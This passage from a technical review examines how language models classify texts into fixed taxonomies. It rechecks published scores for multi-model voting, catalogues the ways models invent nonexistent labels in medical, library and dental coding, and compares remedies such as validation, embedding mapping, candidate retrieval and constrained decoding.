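The other columns still allow an estimate of set accuracy. For a single text, set accuracy equals F1 / (2 − F1). This curve bends upwards, so the average set accuracy can't be lower than the curve's value at the average F1. For Claude 3.5, that minimum is 0.55 / 1.45, or 0.38. Set accuracy also can't exceed precision, so the maximum is 0.46. The published figure of 0.52 is above that maximum.

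Precision, recall and F1 pass the checks that set accuracy fails. Average F1 over texts can't exceed the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and it doesn't for any of the ten models. The figures also fit the label counts. For example, Claude 3.5 gave 6.32 labels per text at a precision of 0.46, which implies about 2.9 correct labels, and its recall of 0.79 on 4.01 expert categories implies about 3.2. The two estimates needn't match exactly, because Kamen averages over texts, but they are within about 13% of each other for nine models and 20% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. The invention rates also agree with the average numbers of labels before and after filtering, to within about 0.2 percentage points.

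These checks support the main pattern in the table: the models rarely invented categories, every model assigned too many labels, and recall was well above precision. The checks can't confirm that the experts chose the right categories or that the software matched labels correctly.

### Newer models

All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026. On a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025 scores 146 and its Gemini 3.1 Pro of February 2026 scores 155. The Gemini models Kamen tested, 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, are earlier and lighter than both. The exact scores in the table are therefore not reliable estimates of how a current model would perform.

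Nobody appears to have repeated the test with models released in 2026. The closest recent work, *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), can't update Kamen's numbers, but it describes large language models as still error-prone on taxonomies with hundreds of similar labels. Its example is a shop that separates "Women's Western Wear" from "Women's Ethnic Wear", where the right answer depends on how the shop defines each category. However, it cites studies from 2023 and 2025 for the claim that zero-shot models do worse than models trained on the task.

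*GHiML* (2026) found both invalid and excess labels when a model classified seabed photographs. When the model answered freely, software could match only 0.10 categories per image to the official scheme in one collection and 0.87 in another, while annotators had assigned 1.42 and 3.09. When the prompt included the scheme, the model assigned more labels than the annotators in both collections. Naming organisms and seabed types in photographs is a different task from sorting news, but the results show that putting the taxonomy in the prompt can fix the problem of invalid labels and still leave excess ones.

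### Combining the ten answers by vote

In the follow-up, Kamen and Kamen (2025), in *Majority Rules*, combined the ten models' answers to the same 8,660 texts. They gave each proposed category *c* a relevance score:

R(c) = (N_c / N) × (L_c / L_max) × Prox_c

N_c is the number of models that chose the category and N is the number of models in the vote. L_c is the category's tier and L_max is the deepest tier, so narrower categories score higher. Prox_c measures how close the category is, on average, to the nearest label in each of the other models' answers. Kamen and Kamen don't say how to calculate the closeness of two categories, so nobody could reproduce the scores from the formula alone. The combined answer keeps every category that scores at least 0.65, a threshold they chose.

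They report that F1 rose from 0.55 for the best single model to 0.73 with two models, 0.76 with three, 0.82 with five, 0.87 with eight and 0.92 with all ten. They also report that voting eliminated invented labels and produced results that approach or surpass those of human experts. Neither paper reports how often two experts agreed on these texts, so the 0.92 can't be compared with a human score.

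However the models vote, the combined answer cannot contain an invented category, because Kamen and Kamen restrict it to categories in the taxonomy. A program that checked a single model's labels against the taxonomy would also eliminate inventions.

### The fiction passage

Kamen and Kamen work through one example, from a fantasy story about magic, demons and a prophecy. (The passage is not news, so the dataset is broader than Kamen's description of it.) The experts chose Fiction and Young Adult Literature. The ten models gave 31 labels between them:

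| Label | Votes | Chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Books and Literature | 9 | No |
| Fiction | 9 | Yes |
| Young Adult Literature | 6 | Yes |
| Pop Culture | 2 | No |
| Fantasy, Science, Genetics, Religion & Spirituality, Sensitive Topics | 1 each | No |

Some of the stray labels have an obvious source in the text. A character shouts "It's genetic!", and Mistral returned Science and Genetics. Grok returned only Religion & Spirituality and Sensitive Topics, so it missed both of the experts' categories. Sensitive Topics is a heading in *IAB Content Taxonomy 2.2*, but it is outside the general-purpose part that Kamen used. LLaMA 3 8B invented the category Fantasy. The taxonomy has Fantasy Movies, Fantasy Sports, and Sci-fi and Fantasy, but not Fantasy alone.

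Kamen and Kamen report scores of 1.00 for Fiction and 0.79 for Young Adult Literature, but their formula can't produce either number. Fiction got nine of ten votes and Young Adult Literature got six, so their scores can't exceed 0.9 and 0.6. Both categories are at tier 2 of a four-tier taxonomy, which halves those limits to 0.45 and 0.30. Neither would reach the threshold, and the combined answer would be empty.

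With a threshold of 0.65, the formula as written can never select a tier 2 category, even if all ten models choose it, because the highest possible score at that tier is 0.5. This would affect many other texts, since every category under Pets, Movies and Science is at tier 2.

L_max could instead mean the depth of the branch, which is two tiers for Books and Literature. The limits then return to 0.9 and 0.6, still below the reported scores. The paper also mentions arithmetic and geometric averages of the three factors as alternatives, but neither can give 1.00 to a category that one model left out. Dividing all scores by the highest one would give Fiction exactly 1.00. Kamen and Kamen don't describe any such step, and it would let at least one category pass the threshold for every text that got any valid label, even if the models disagreed completely.

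On this passage, plain voting gives exactly the experts' answer when combined with a rule that drops a parent category if its subcategories are also chosen. Voting removes the stray labels, because few models share them, and leaves three categories that each have more than half of the votes. Voting alone can't remove Books and Literature, which nine models chose, but the rule drops it because it is the parent of the other two.

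Parent exclusion may matter more than the vote. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT OSS-120B each returned the experts' two categories plus the parent category Books and Literature, so parent exclusion alone would make all four answers match the experts' exactly. Across the ten models, it would cut the number of labels from 31 to 21 and the average inflation ratio from 1.55 to 1.05. These figures come from one passage, and parent categories may account for less of the excess in others. Neither paper reports how the single models score after parent exclusion, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from combining models.

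### Can the vote's scores be right?

Kamen and Kamen publish results for thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The last column of the table gives the lowest of precision, recall and F1, which is an upper bound on set accuracy.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Set accuracy as published | Highest possible set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
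| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the combined answers missed more than half of the experts' categories, yet the published set accuracy is perfect. The accuracy column is identical to the precision column at all ten thresholds, which suggests that the software ignored missed categories or that someone copied the column.

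Kamen and Kamen chose a threshold of 0.65 because it gave the highest F1 on the same 8,660 texts that they used for the final score. This is unlikely to have inflated the result much, because they chose from only ten thresholds and tested them on many texts. Even the worst threshold gave an F1 of 0.58, above the best single model's 0.55. The comparison is still uneven, because they used expert labels to set the vote's threshold but not to adjust the single models. A user with a different taxonomy would need labelled texts to choose a threshold, so the complete method is not strictly zero-shot.

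The recall of 0.93 that Kamen and Kamen report is also hard to obtain by counting votes. The tier and closeness factors can only lower a score, so even if both equal 1, a threshold of 0.65 requires seven votes out of ten. If each model missed the experts' categories at its published rate, independently of the others, requiring seven votes would give a recall of about 0.73, six votes about 0.90 and five about 0.97. The reported recall is therefore plausible only if the real threshold was lower than the formula implies. An undescribed rescaling of the scores could have had that effect.

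The two models' combined F1 of 0.73 would also be hard to reach if the same threshold applied, because a category would then need votes from both Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek. Recall could be no higher than Gemini's own 0.72, so precision would have to be at least 0.74. Individually, the models had precisions of 0.46 and 0.45. They would have to agree on nearly everything Gemini got right and disagree on most of what they got wrong. This is possible, but on the fiction passage the two models gave identical answers, including the redundant parent.

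### Votes from models that make the same mistakes

Kamen and Kamen justify voting with the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more often than not and the voters' errors are independent. Kamen and Kamen assume that different language models make at least partly independent errors, but don't measure whether these ten do.

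Other research finds a good deal of overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Six of Kamen and Kamen's ten models form three pairs from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies repeated attempts by one model at mathematics problems, gives a formula for the cost of this overlap:

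N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of votes, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and N_eff is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. At a correlation of 0.3, ten votes are as informative as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise that figure above 3.3. Gains from adding models should therefore shrink quickly, but in Kamen and Kamen's results F1 rises by 0.03 between five models and seven, and by 0.05 between eight and ten.

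Voting has had mixed results elsewhere. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

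*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) is closer to taxonomy work, because its models classify text about compliance with accounting standards. It compared combinations of three models against 8,837 human annotations. The best single model had an F1 of 0.713, weighted by how common each category was. The best method of combining answers without labelled examples reached 0.722, and one that pooled the models' confidence scores reached 0.672. A combiner trained on labelled examples reached 0.817. One of the three models had an F1 of only 0.095, which put simple voting at a disadvantage. Still, the large gain came from using labelled examples to learn which models to trust.

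Some evidence also supports voting. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites Kamen and Kamen's gain of up to 65% and also describes a study by Naik in which precision rose from 73.1% with one model to 93.9% with two and 95.6% with three. That study had only 78 cases and required multiple-choice questions.

Voting may work better when models assign several categories than when they choose a single answer. In a multiple-choice test, a majority vote can't help if most models favour the same wrong option. In Kamen's task, the models' main fault was listing too many categories, and a vote removes any extra category that few models share, as it did with Genetics and Pop Culture. An improvement in precision is therefore credible, but the paper doesn't establish an F1 of 0.92, because its published formula can't produce the scores in its own example.

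Voting is also expensive. At the prices Kamen and Kamen list, sending a million tokens of text to all ten models costs about $12.10, compared with $0.80 for Claude 3.5 alone and $0.15 for GPT OSS-120B alone. Checking labels against the taxonomy and dropping redundant parents need no further model calls.

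## Labels that do not exist in the taxonomy

Researchers often report invented labels as a single number, but a model can produce them in at least five ways, and a fix for one can make another worse.

### Five kinds of invention

Some invented labels are correctly formatted codes that nobody ever issued. For example, ICD-10-CM has M25.561, M25.562 and M25.569 for pain in the right knee, the left knee and an unspecified knee, but no M25.563.

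Some invented labels are plausible names that the vocabulary lacks. In *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment*, Chow, Kao and Li (2024) asked ChatGPT to assign Library of Congress subject headings to university theses. Its answers included "Growth mindset" and "Laser annealing", which are real topics but not headings.

Sometimes an invented label names a concept that the vocabulary has under a different name. ChatGPT proposed "Zooarchaeology", but the official heading is "Animal remains (Archaeology)". The Library of Congress records the first term as a variant of the second, so a program can look up the exact replacement.

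A label can also be real but come from the wrong list. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to assign occupation codes to American résumés and had to allow for codes from older editions of the taxonomy. One label ChatGPT proposed for the theses, "Respiratory distress syndrome, Newborn", seems to come from another vocabulary. Chow and colleagues treat it as more precise than the official headings, but it is also a standard heading in MeSH, the vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine.

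Finally, a model can join real parts into a whole that the taxonomy doesn't allow. "Cardiovascular system" is a valid heading and "Risk factors" is a valid subdivision, but cataloguers may attach "Risk factors" only to diseases. With Yoshimura and Kashima's full-path prompt, the model made similar errors by attaching a correct topic to the wrong scientific field.

All five differ from applying a real category wrongly. Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, asked Microsoft's Copilot for the Dewey number of a book about bush walking. Copilot gave the number for hazardous materials and explained that walkers might carry camping fuel. The number is wrong but exists, so checking it against the official list would not reveal the error.

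A model can also give a real code the wrong meaning. Dobreski and Hastings counted a number as valid only if it existed and meant what the chatbot said it meant. Copilot gave 25 answers in the Library of Congress Classification, which libraries use for shelving, and 12 failed this test. All 12 numbers existed, but Copilot had described them wrongly. A program that checked only whether the numbers existed would have accepted all 25.

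### Medical codes from memory

Models invent codes most often when they have to produce a code without seeing the list. In an early test, Ali Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave several models the descriptions of more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from a year of routine care and asked for the code matching each one. This is easier than coding a patient's notes, because the model doesn't have to work out the diagnosis. According to Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), GPT-4 did best, but it returned the exact code for only 33.9% of ICD-10-CM descriptions. It did better on the older and smaller ICD-9-CM (45.9%) and on CPT, a list of medical procedures (49.8%).

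These figures don't show how often the models invented codes, because many wrong answers were real codes. For example, GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate" when the correct label was "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction". The models are also nearly three years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

*Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (Lee and Lindsey, 2024) tested whether eight models could recognise nonexistent codes. Lee and Lindsey made fakes by changing real codes slightly, for instance in the last character, mixed them into lists and told the models to name only the real codes. Seven models scored zero because they supplied names for the fakes, and GPT-4 scored 36%. When the models were asked to pick out the fakes, the best score was 45%. Five of the eight models failed on individual codes even though they had correctly named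 every ICD chapter, the broadest tier of the taxonomy.

The experiment has two apparent weaknesses. Most of the scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests only about eleven trials per model. The sample prompt in the paper also presents codes such as A12.01 as real and A12.0Z as a fake, but ICD-10 has no codes beginning with A12, because it skips from A09 to A15. If Lee and Lindsey built their test lists in the same way, a model that rejected every code would have been right, and the scores don't measure how well models separate real codes from fakes.

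### Library headings and gaps in the numbering

In January 2024, Chow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 30 theses. The prompt contained three worked examples but no list of headings. An experienced cataloguer checked the model's headings and found that only seven theses (23%) had no invalid ones.

A single invalid heading is enough to fail a thesis, so the share of theses that fail can be much higher than the share of headings that are invalid. ChatGPT gave each thesis three to five headings. If each thesis had four, and 70% of all headings were valid with the errors spread at random, about 24% of theses would have no invalid headings (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The result is therefore compatible with most of the headings being valid.

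Later studies that counted individual headings found similar or somewhat lower rates. In May 2024, Dobreski and Hastings gave 50 textbook exercises on subject headings to the free versions of three chatbots. They judged 63% of ChatGPT's headings valid, 52% of Copilot's and 48% of Gemini's. Some invented headings had extra subdivisions, such as "Deserts – China – Periodicals – In Chinese". Others included the book's title.

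Holstrom, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, tested ChatGPT and Copilot about a year later on 40 books and articles, ten of which Holstrom had made up. About 26% of ChatGPT's headings and 41% of Copilot's were not authorized. The ten models Kamen tested, whose prompt listed the permitted categories, invented 0.7% to 5.9% of their labels on the much smaller IAB taxonomy.

Holstrom suggests that the chatbots, especially Copilot, often copied headings from existing library records. Copilot's results fit that explanation, since 29% of its headings for well-known books were unauthorized, compared with 49% for made-up books and 51% for online articles, which libraries rarely catalogue. ChatGPT's share of unauthorized headings stayed between 25% and 27% for all four groups, so copying doesn't seem to explain its results.

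Dobreski and Hastings also tested two systems of shelf numbers, Dewey and the Library of Congress Classification. They recorded whether each wrong answer was a nonexistent label or a real one that didn't fit. For subject headings, they judged only the best heading in each response.

| Chatbot | Dewey: nonexistent / all wrong answers | Library of Congress Classification: nonexistent / all wrong answers | Subject headings: nonexistent / all wrong answers |
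|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 / 17 | 2 / 20 | 5 / 23 |
| Copilot | 2 / 21 | 0 / 19 | 26 / 45 |
| Gemini | 0 / 19 | 8 / 22 | 19 / 33 |
| Total | 4 / 57 (7%) | 10 / 61 (16%) | 50 / 101 (50%) |

The chatbots did badly at assigning both Dewey and Library of Congress numbers, but few of their wrong Dewey numbers were invented. Dobreski and Hastings explain that most simple combinations of digits mean something in Dewey, while the Library of Congress Classification has many gaps. A wrong guess in Dewey is therefore usually a real number for another subject. In a system with many gaps, a wrong guess is more likely to be a number that doesn't exist, which software can detect.

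How often a model invents codes depends both on the model and on what share of the possible codes the taxonomy uses. ICD-10-CM uses a very small share. A letter followed by six digits allows 26 million strings, but the list has fewer than 75,000 billable codes. A model that guesses the last few characters will therefore often write a code that doesn't exist.

### Dental codes after training

A language model trained on labelled examples can still produce codes that are not in those examples. In *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding*, Annareddy, Noori and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic dental notes that used ten procedure codes, all beginning with D, and trained two small language models on them. One model's answers contained 42 different labels, at least 32 of which were not among the ten codes. These included K0409 and P0310, which do not exist in the dental taxonomy. The other model produced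 T1234.

The sample notes that Annareddy and colleagues print already contain the answers, so the task should have been easy. One note includes "CDT-D7140 Extraction", but the trained model returned both the correct code, D7140, and K0409, which doesn't exist.

GPT-4o-mini had a few examples in its prompt but no training on the task. It found the right procedures but sometimes added codes from SNODENT, a vocabulary of dental diagnoses. Annareddy and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier, whose usual error was to leave out a procedure.

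The two trained language models are very small by current standards, at roughly a billion parameters each, and real dental notes are less uniform than synthetic ones. The study therefore shows that a model can still invent codes after training, but not how often a large model would do so after similar training.

### Checking against the official list

The simplest remedy is to look up every label in the taxonomy after the model answers. A program can then delete a label that has no match, pass it to a person or return it to the model.

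Deleting an invented label can remove the only information an answer gives about some aspect of the text. In Kamen and Kamen's fiction passage, LLaMA 3 8B returned "Fantasy", which isn't an IAB category, and missed the experts' category, Fiction. Deleting "Fantasy" raises precision but doesn't supply Fiction, and if "Fantasy" was the model's only attempt to name the genre, the answer no longer includes one.

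A better check also looks up variant names and old codes. A library's authority file records variant names alongside official ones, so it can be used to match "Zooarchaeology" to the right heading without guesswork. Crosswalk tables list the current codes that replaced those in older editions. Achananuparp and colleagues looked up each invalid occupation code in these tables, going through several editions if necessary. When an old occupation corresponded to several new ones, they asked the model to choose the most likely. The model's choice can be wrong even though the resulting code is valid.

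In *Better Recommendations*, Tang and Jiang (2025) return the results of the check to the model. The model proposes subject headings, and a program searches for each one in the Library of Congress's online service, which returns official forms and related headings. The model then revises its list. Tang and Jiang built this into a custom version of ChatGPT, a browser extension and a server that other models can use. They report enthusiastic feedback from cataloguers but no error rates, so it isn't clear how often the model picks the right heading from the alternatives.

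Checking only whether a code exists cannot detect a real code with the wrong meaning. If the model gives both the code and its name, a program can compare that name with the official one. For example, if a model writes "M25.562, pain in right knee", the name doesn't match the code, which means pain in the left knee, and a person can decide which is right. Achananuparp and colleagues' prompt asks for both a code and a title, but their repair step acts only on codes missing from the taxonomy, so it would leave a real code with the wrong title unchanged.

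### Replacing an invention with the nearest category

A program can replace an invented label with the closest real one instead of deleting it. The result depends on how the program measures closeness.

Matching invented labels to real ones by spelling works for little besides typing errors. Applied to the whole IAB taxonomy, Yoshimura and Kashima's nearest-name rule would rank "Cats" above "Fiction" as a replacement for "Fantasy", because turning "Fantasy" into "Cats" takes four single-letter edits and turning it into "Fiction" takes five. "Fantasy Movies" would rank lower still, at seven edits. Yoshimura and Kashima reduce this risk by comparing the answer only with the candidates in the current prompt.

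Codes can be spelled alike by accident. The invented code M25.563 is one character away from the codes for the right knee, the left knee and an unspecified knee. A program that replaces it with any of the three produces a valid code, but has no information about which knee hurts.

Achananuparp and colleagues compare words. If a code is missing from both the current taxonomy and the crosswalk tables, their program takes the title that the model gave and calculates, for each of the 1,016 official titles:

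overlap = (number of words in the model's title that also appear in the official title) / (number of words in the model's title)

It then chooses the official title with the highest overlap. This finds the right title when the model has written it beside a wrong code, because the overlap is 1. It works less well when the title is also invented, as with "Data Engineer". "Data Scientists", "Data Entry Keyers" and "Data Warehousing Specialists" each contain one of its two words, so they tie at 0.5 and the formula can't choose between them. "Engineer" doesn't count as a match for "Engineers", so engineering titles without the word "data" score zero.

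A third method compares meanings using an embedding model, which converts each label into a list of numbers so that labels with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then find the real category whose list is closest to the invented label's, even if the two labels share no words.

The German National Library's system works this way, mapping the models' free keywords to GND terms. Experts who rated the results of the GND competition ranked this system first, so the mapping can work well. But Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, report a serious fault in its early results. The competition's list of about 200,000 terms left out named entities such as countries, so when a model correctly named a country, the program assigned the nearest term in the list, which was often unrelated.

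Before the mapping, anyone checking the keywords could have seen that the country was missing from the list. The mapping replaced it with a valid GND term that was wrong, although the original keyword had described the book sensibly. The record then contained only valid GND terms, so a hallucination ratio would have been zero.

Kluge and Kähler first tried discarding matches whose keyword and term fell below a similarity threshold, but no threshold was enough to prevent these errors. This is probably because a country's name can be closer in meaning to a wrong term than two differently worded concepts in a correct match are to each other. A threshold strict enough to remove the wrong match would also remove the correct one.

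To solve this, Kluge and Kähler added 109,382 named entities from the library's own catalogue to the list, mapped the keywords to this larger list, and only then deleted everything outside the competition's vocabulary. A keyword with no equivalent in that vocabulary, such as a country's name, could now match its own entry, and the program removed it instead of replacing it. They report fewer false positives as a result.

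### Inventing a label on purpose

A technique from August 2026 starts by having a cheap language model invent a category. The prompt includes a few examples of a furniture shop's category paths and tells the model to make up a new one for a customer's search. A program then compares the invented path with every real one and returns the closest in meaning. The search "brown coffee table" again produces a living-room path that doesn't exist, but the program now replaces it with the shop's actual category for coffee tables.

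An invented path is better to compare with the real categories than the customer's words are, because it is written like the real paths and includes context, such as the living room, that the customer didn't type. The user also doesn't have to send the taxonomy with every request, because the program needs to convert the real paths into numbers only once. This makes the method attractive for large taxonomies and small models.

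Like the German library's mapping, this search always returns the closest path, even if the shop doesn't sell the product. If a customer searches for a surfboard, the model can invent a sensible path for surfboards, but the program will still return a category of furniture or household goods. One successful search for a coffee table doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Showing the model likely candidates

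In candidate retrieval, a program compares the text with every category, usually by meaning, and puts the ten or hundred closest in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorized any codes.

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested this with 33 models on the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 categories. They used 437 short expressions in Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. For each one, the program retrieved between 10 and 200 likely matches from a thesaurus of 73,563 medical expressions. The prompt told the model to choose one code or return an empty answer if nothing fitted.

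With the search results, invalid codes almost disappeared for most models, and accuracy improved. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.43 to between about 0.70 and 0.74. Most of the improvement came from the search engine itself. Always taking its first result, without a language model, gave an F1 of 0.80, higher than GPT-4o's. The best model, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87.

In the published version of their study, de Almeida and colleagues hypothesize that the search results also prevented invented codes, but they didn't test this. The preprint, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), states it as a finding.

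The structure of ICPC-2 may also explain why the models invented few codes. Each code is a letter for one of 17 chapters followed by two digits, which allows about 1,700 combinations. About 1,300 of these are real categories, so a model that guessed at random within this format would produce a real code roughly three times out of four. Most of the models did choose codes from the search results they were shown, so the results probably helped. But the same method might produce more invented codes in a taxonomy such as ICD-10-CM, where a smaller share of well-formed codes are real.

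The remaining errors were real codes that didn't fit. De Almeida and colleagues sorted the false positives by cause:

| What the model had to choose from | Share of false positives |
|---|---|
| A correct code was in the search results, but the model chose another | 49% |
| The expression was too vague for any code, but the model chose one anyway | 35% |
| A correct code existed, but the search had missed it | 16% |

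In the last two rows, which make up about half of the false positives, an empty answer would have been better than any available code. The prompt allowed empty answers, but the models rarely gave them, and at least one model chose a code for an unintelligible expression. A model working from memory might have invented a code in these cases, but these models chose real codes from the list they were given.

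Retrieving more candidates helps only a little. The ten closest matches contained no correct code for 16% of the expressions, and the 200 closest still contained none for 13%. De Almeida and colleagues estimate that a perfect search engine would raise the models' scores by at most about 4%. Further improvement would have to come from the models choosing better among the candidates and more often choosing none.

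### Blocking invalid answers as the model writes

Constrained decoding makes it impossible to write an invented label. Before the model starts, a program arranges all the permitted names in a tree, with names that begin the same way sharing a branch. At each step, the program looks up which tokens could continue a permitted name and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

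new probability of a permitted token = its old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens

The model can finish its answer only at the end of a complete category name, so every answer is in the taxonomy. But the program checks only whether the answer so far can still become a category name, so a promising first word can lead the model to a wrong category.

Suppose a model is classifying the fantasy story and the permitted names are Fiction, Fantasy Movies and Fantasy Sports. Assume each word is one token. For the first word, the model gives "Fantasy" a probability of 0.6 and "Fiction" 0.4. After "Fantasy", it gives stopping a high probability, "Movies" 0.03 and "Sports" 0.01. The program blocks stopping because "Fantasy" alone isn't a category, then rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

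| Category | Model's original probability for the whole name | Chance with token-by-token blocking | Chance if the program compares whole names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.400 | 40% | 94.3% |
| Fantasy Movies | 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% | 4.2% |
| Fantasy Sports | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% | 1.4% |

With token-by-token blocking, the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, although it originally assigned Fiction more than 20 times the probability of Fantasy Movies. Without blocking, it would usually have written "Fantasy", which a check against the list would have caught. With blocking, it may write "Fantasy Sports", which passes the check and could put a sports ad beside a story about demons.

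Comparing whole names avoids this problem. The program calculates the model's probability for each complete category and rescales only at the end, as in the last column. The language model then works much like a trained classifier, with a score for every category, but this takes far more computation when the taxonomy is large. A compromise that takes less computation is to keep several partial answers at once and drop the ones whose total probability falls too low.

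Commercial providers let users restrict answers to a fixed list, but they limit its length. Someone who runs an open model can use a longer list. A program that allowed only the printed Library of Congress headings would block valid headings that cataloguers build with subdivisions, so it would also need the rules for combining them.

The permitted answers should also include "None", because constrained decoding otherwise forces the model to choose a category even for a text that fits nowhere. The model may still not use it, as de Almeida and colleagues found when their models rarely returned an empty answer.

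## More categories than the text warrants

Checking labels against the taxonomy does little to reduce category inflation, because most of the extra labels are real categories, as Kamen's test on the IAB taxonomy showed. A program can remove some of them without reading the text, but removing the others requires judging what the text is mainly about.

### Where the extra labels come from

Some extra labels are broad categories listed beside their own subcategories, such as Sports beside Surfing. Parent exclusion removes the broad categories. This overlap can't happen among valid ICD-10-CM codes because they are all leaves, so none is a subcategory of another.

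Other extra labels name topics that are only loosely related to the text. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a book called *Museum Rhetoric: Building Civic Identity in National Spaces*. Cataloguers gave it five headings: museums, national museums, rhetoric, nationalism and cultural property. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, returned ten terms, of which only "Museums" and "Rhetoric" matched. "National identity" and "Cultural heritage" are close to the cataloguers' "nationalism" and "cultural property", while "Civic Engagement" and "Public spaces" reuse words from the subtitle. Parent exclusion wouldn't remove any of these four, because none is just a broader version of another label in the answer.

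A fixed list at least limits how narrow the extra labels can be. *LabelMate* (2026) describes models that made up their own labels for issue reports in software projects. The models produced too many labels, and a lot of them were too narrow to group related reports.

A model can also choose a category for a text that belongs in none. The inflation ratio can't be calculated for that text, because the experts assigned it no labels and the calculation would divide by zero. Some labels look excessive only because the experts left out a category that applies.

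### One label at a time

A trained classifier can give two categories a score of 0.95 each if both clearly apply. A language model writing a list can't do this, because its probabilities for the next token must add up to one. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) studied how those probabilities change as a model writes several labels.

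Ma and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, some of them trained further on the tasks. Two of the four datasets contained texts labelled with emotions, one contained texts labelled with moral values, and one contained puzzles about which objects were in which box. Each prompt included ten labelled examples. Whenever a model was about to write a label, they recorded the probability of each possible label, using the label's first token.

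In the larger and further-trained models, the top label usually had a probability close to 100%. After the model wrote it, the probabilities shifted, and the next label was often just as dominant. In one emotion dataset, the label ranked second at the first step was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. When a model wrote a different label next, it left out the second-ranked label entirely in at least 78% of cases.

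A high probability at one of these steps doesn't mean that the label fits the text well. Suppose a model has already written Surfing and Beach Travel, and the three remaining categories have a 10%, 2% and 1% chance of being right. If the model writes another label and divides its probability among them in the same proportions, the first gets 10/13, or 77%, because the other two are even less likely to be right.

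Ma and colleagues also found that the label probabilities looked much the same whether a model was writing its last label or had more to come, so an operator can't use them to tell where a list should have ended. But the study measured only the probabilities of label names, not the choice between a comma and the closing bracket that ends a list in its answer format. The model may have had a clearer stopping signal there.

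Ma and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a model's whole answer from its internal activity while it wrote the first label. For the instruction-trained 70B model, the classifier's F1 on one emotion dataset was 0.86 for all labels but 0.44 for those after the first. On the other emotion dataset, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, so the later labels were sometimes fairly predictable while the model was writing the first.

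The number of labels a model assigned also depended on the examples in the prompt. As Ma and colleagues raised the share of examples with several labels, the share of answers with several labels rose at roughly the same rate. This suggests that a model partly copies the number of labels in the examples.

A zero-shot prompt has no examples to copy, so the experiment can't show what determines the length of a zero-shot answer. The wording of the instructions is one likely influence, and Kamen's prompt asked for every category that fitted. Ma and colleagues suspect that single-label tasks dominated the models' training, which would, if anything, lead to too few labels. Writing labels one at a time may therefore explain why the number of labels matches the text poorly, but not why all of Kamen's models gave too many. Ma and colleagues also tested only Llama models, on text datasets with at most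 11 labels.

### When an extra label is worth including

Even a system with accurate probabilities can raise its F1 score by assigning more labels than the experts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a system maximises F1 by including every category whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. If the best achievable F1 is 0.70, the system should include every category with at least a 35% chance of being right.

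The reason is visible in the formula for pooled F1. Let *e* be the number of expert labels, *m* the number of labels from the model, and TP the number that match:

F1 = 2TP / (e + m)

Adding a label with probability *p* of being right raises *m* by 1 and TP by *p* on average. The new score is at least as high as the old one if

(2TP + 2p) / (e + m + 1) ≥ 2TP / (e + m), which simplifies to p ≥ F1 / 2

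*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold by calculus.

Suppose a publisher has many articles, and each has six possible categories with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If these probabilities are accurate, experts assign an average of 2.6 categories per article, which is the sum of the six. The table shows what happens as a program includes more categories, starting with the most likely. In the last two columns, the less serious kind of error counts as 1 and the more serious kind counts as 5.

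| Labels per article | Inflation ratio | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per article if misses cost 5 | Cost per article if false alarms cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
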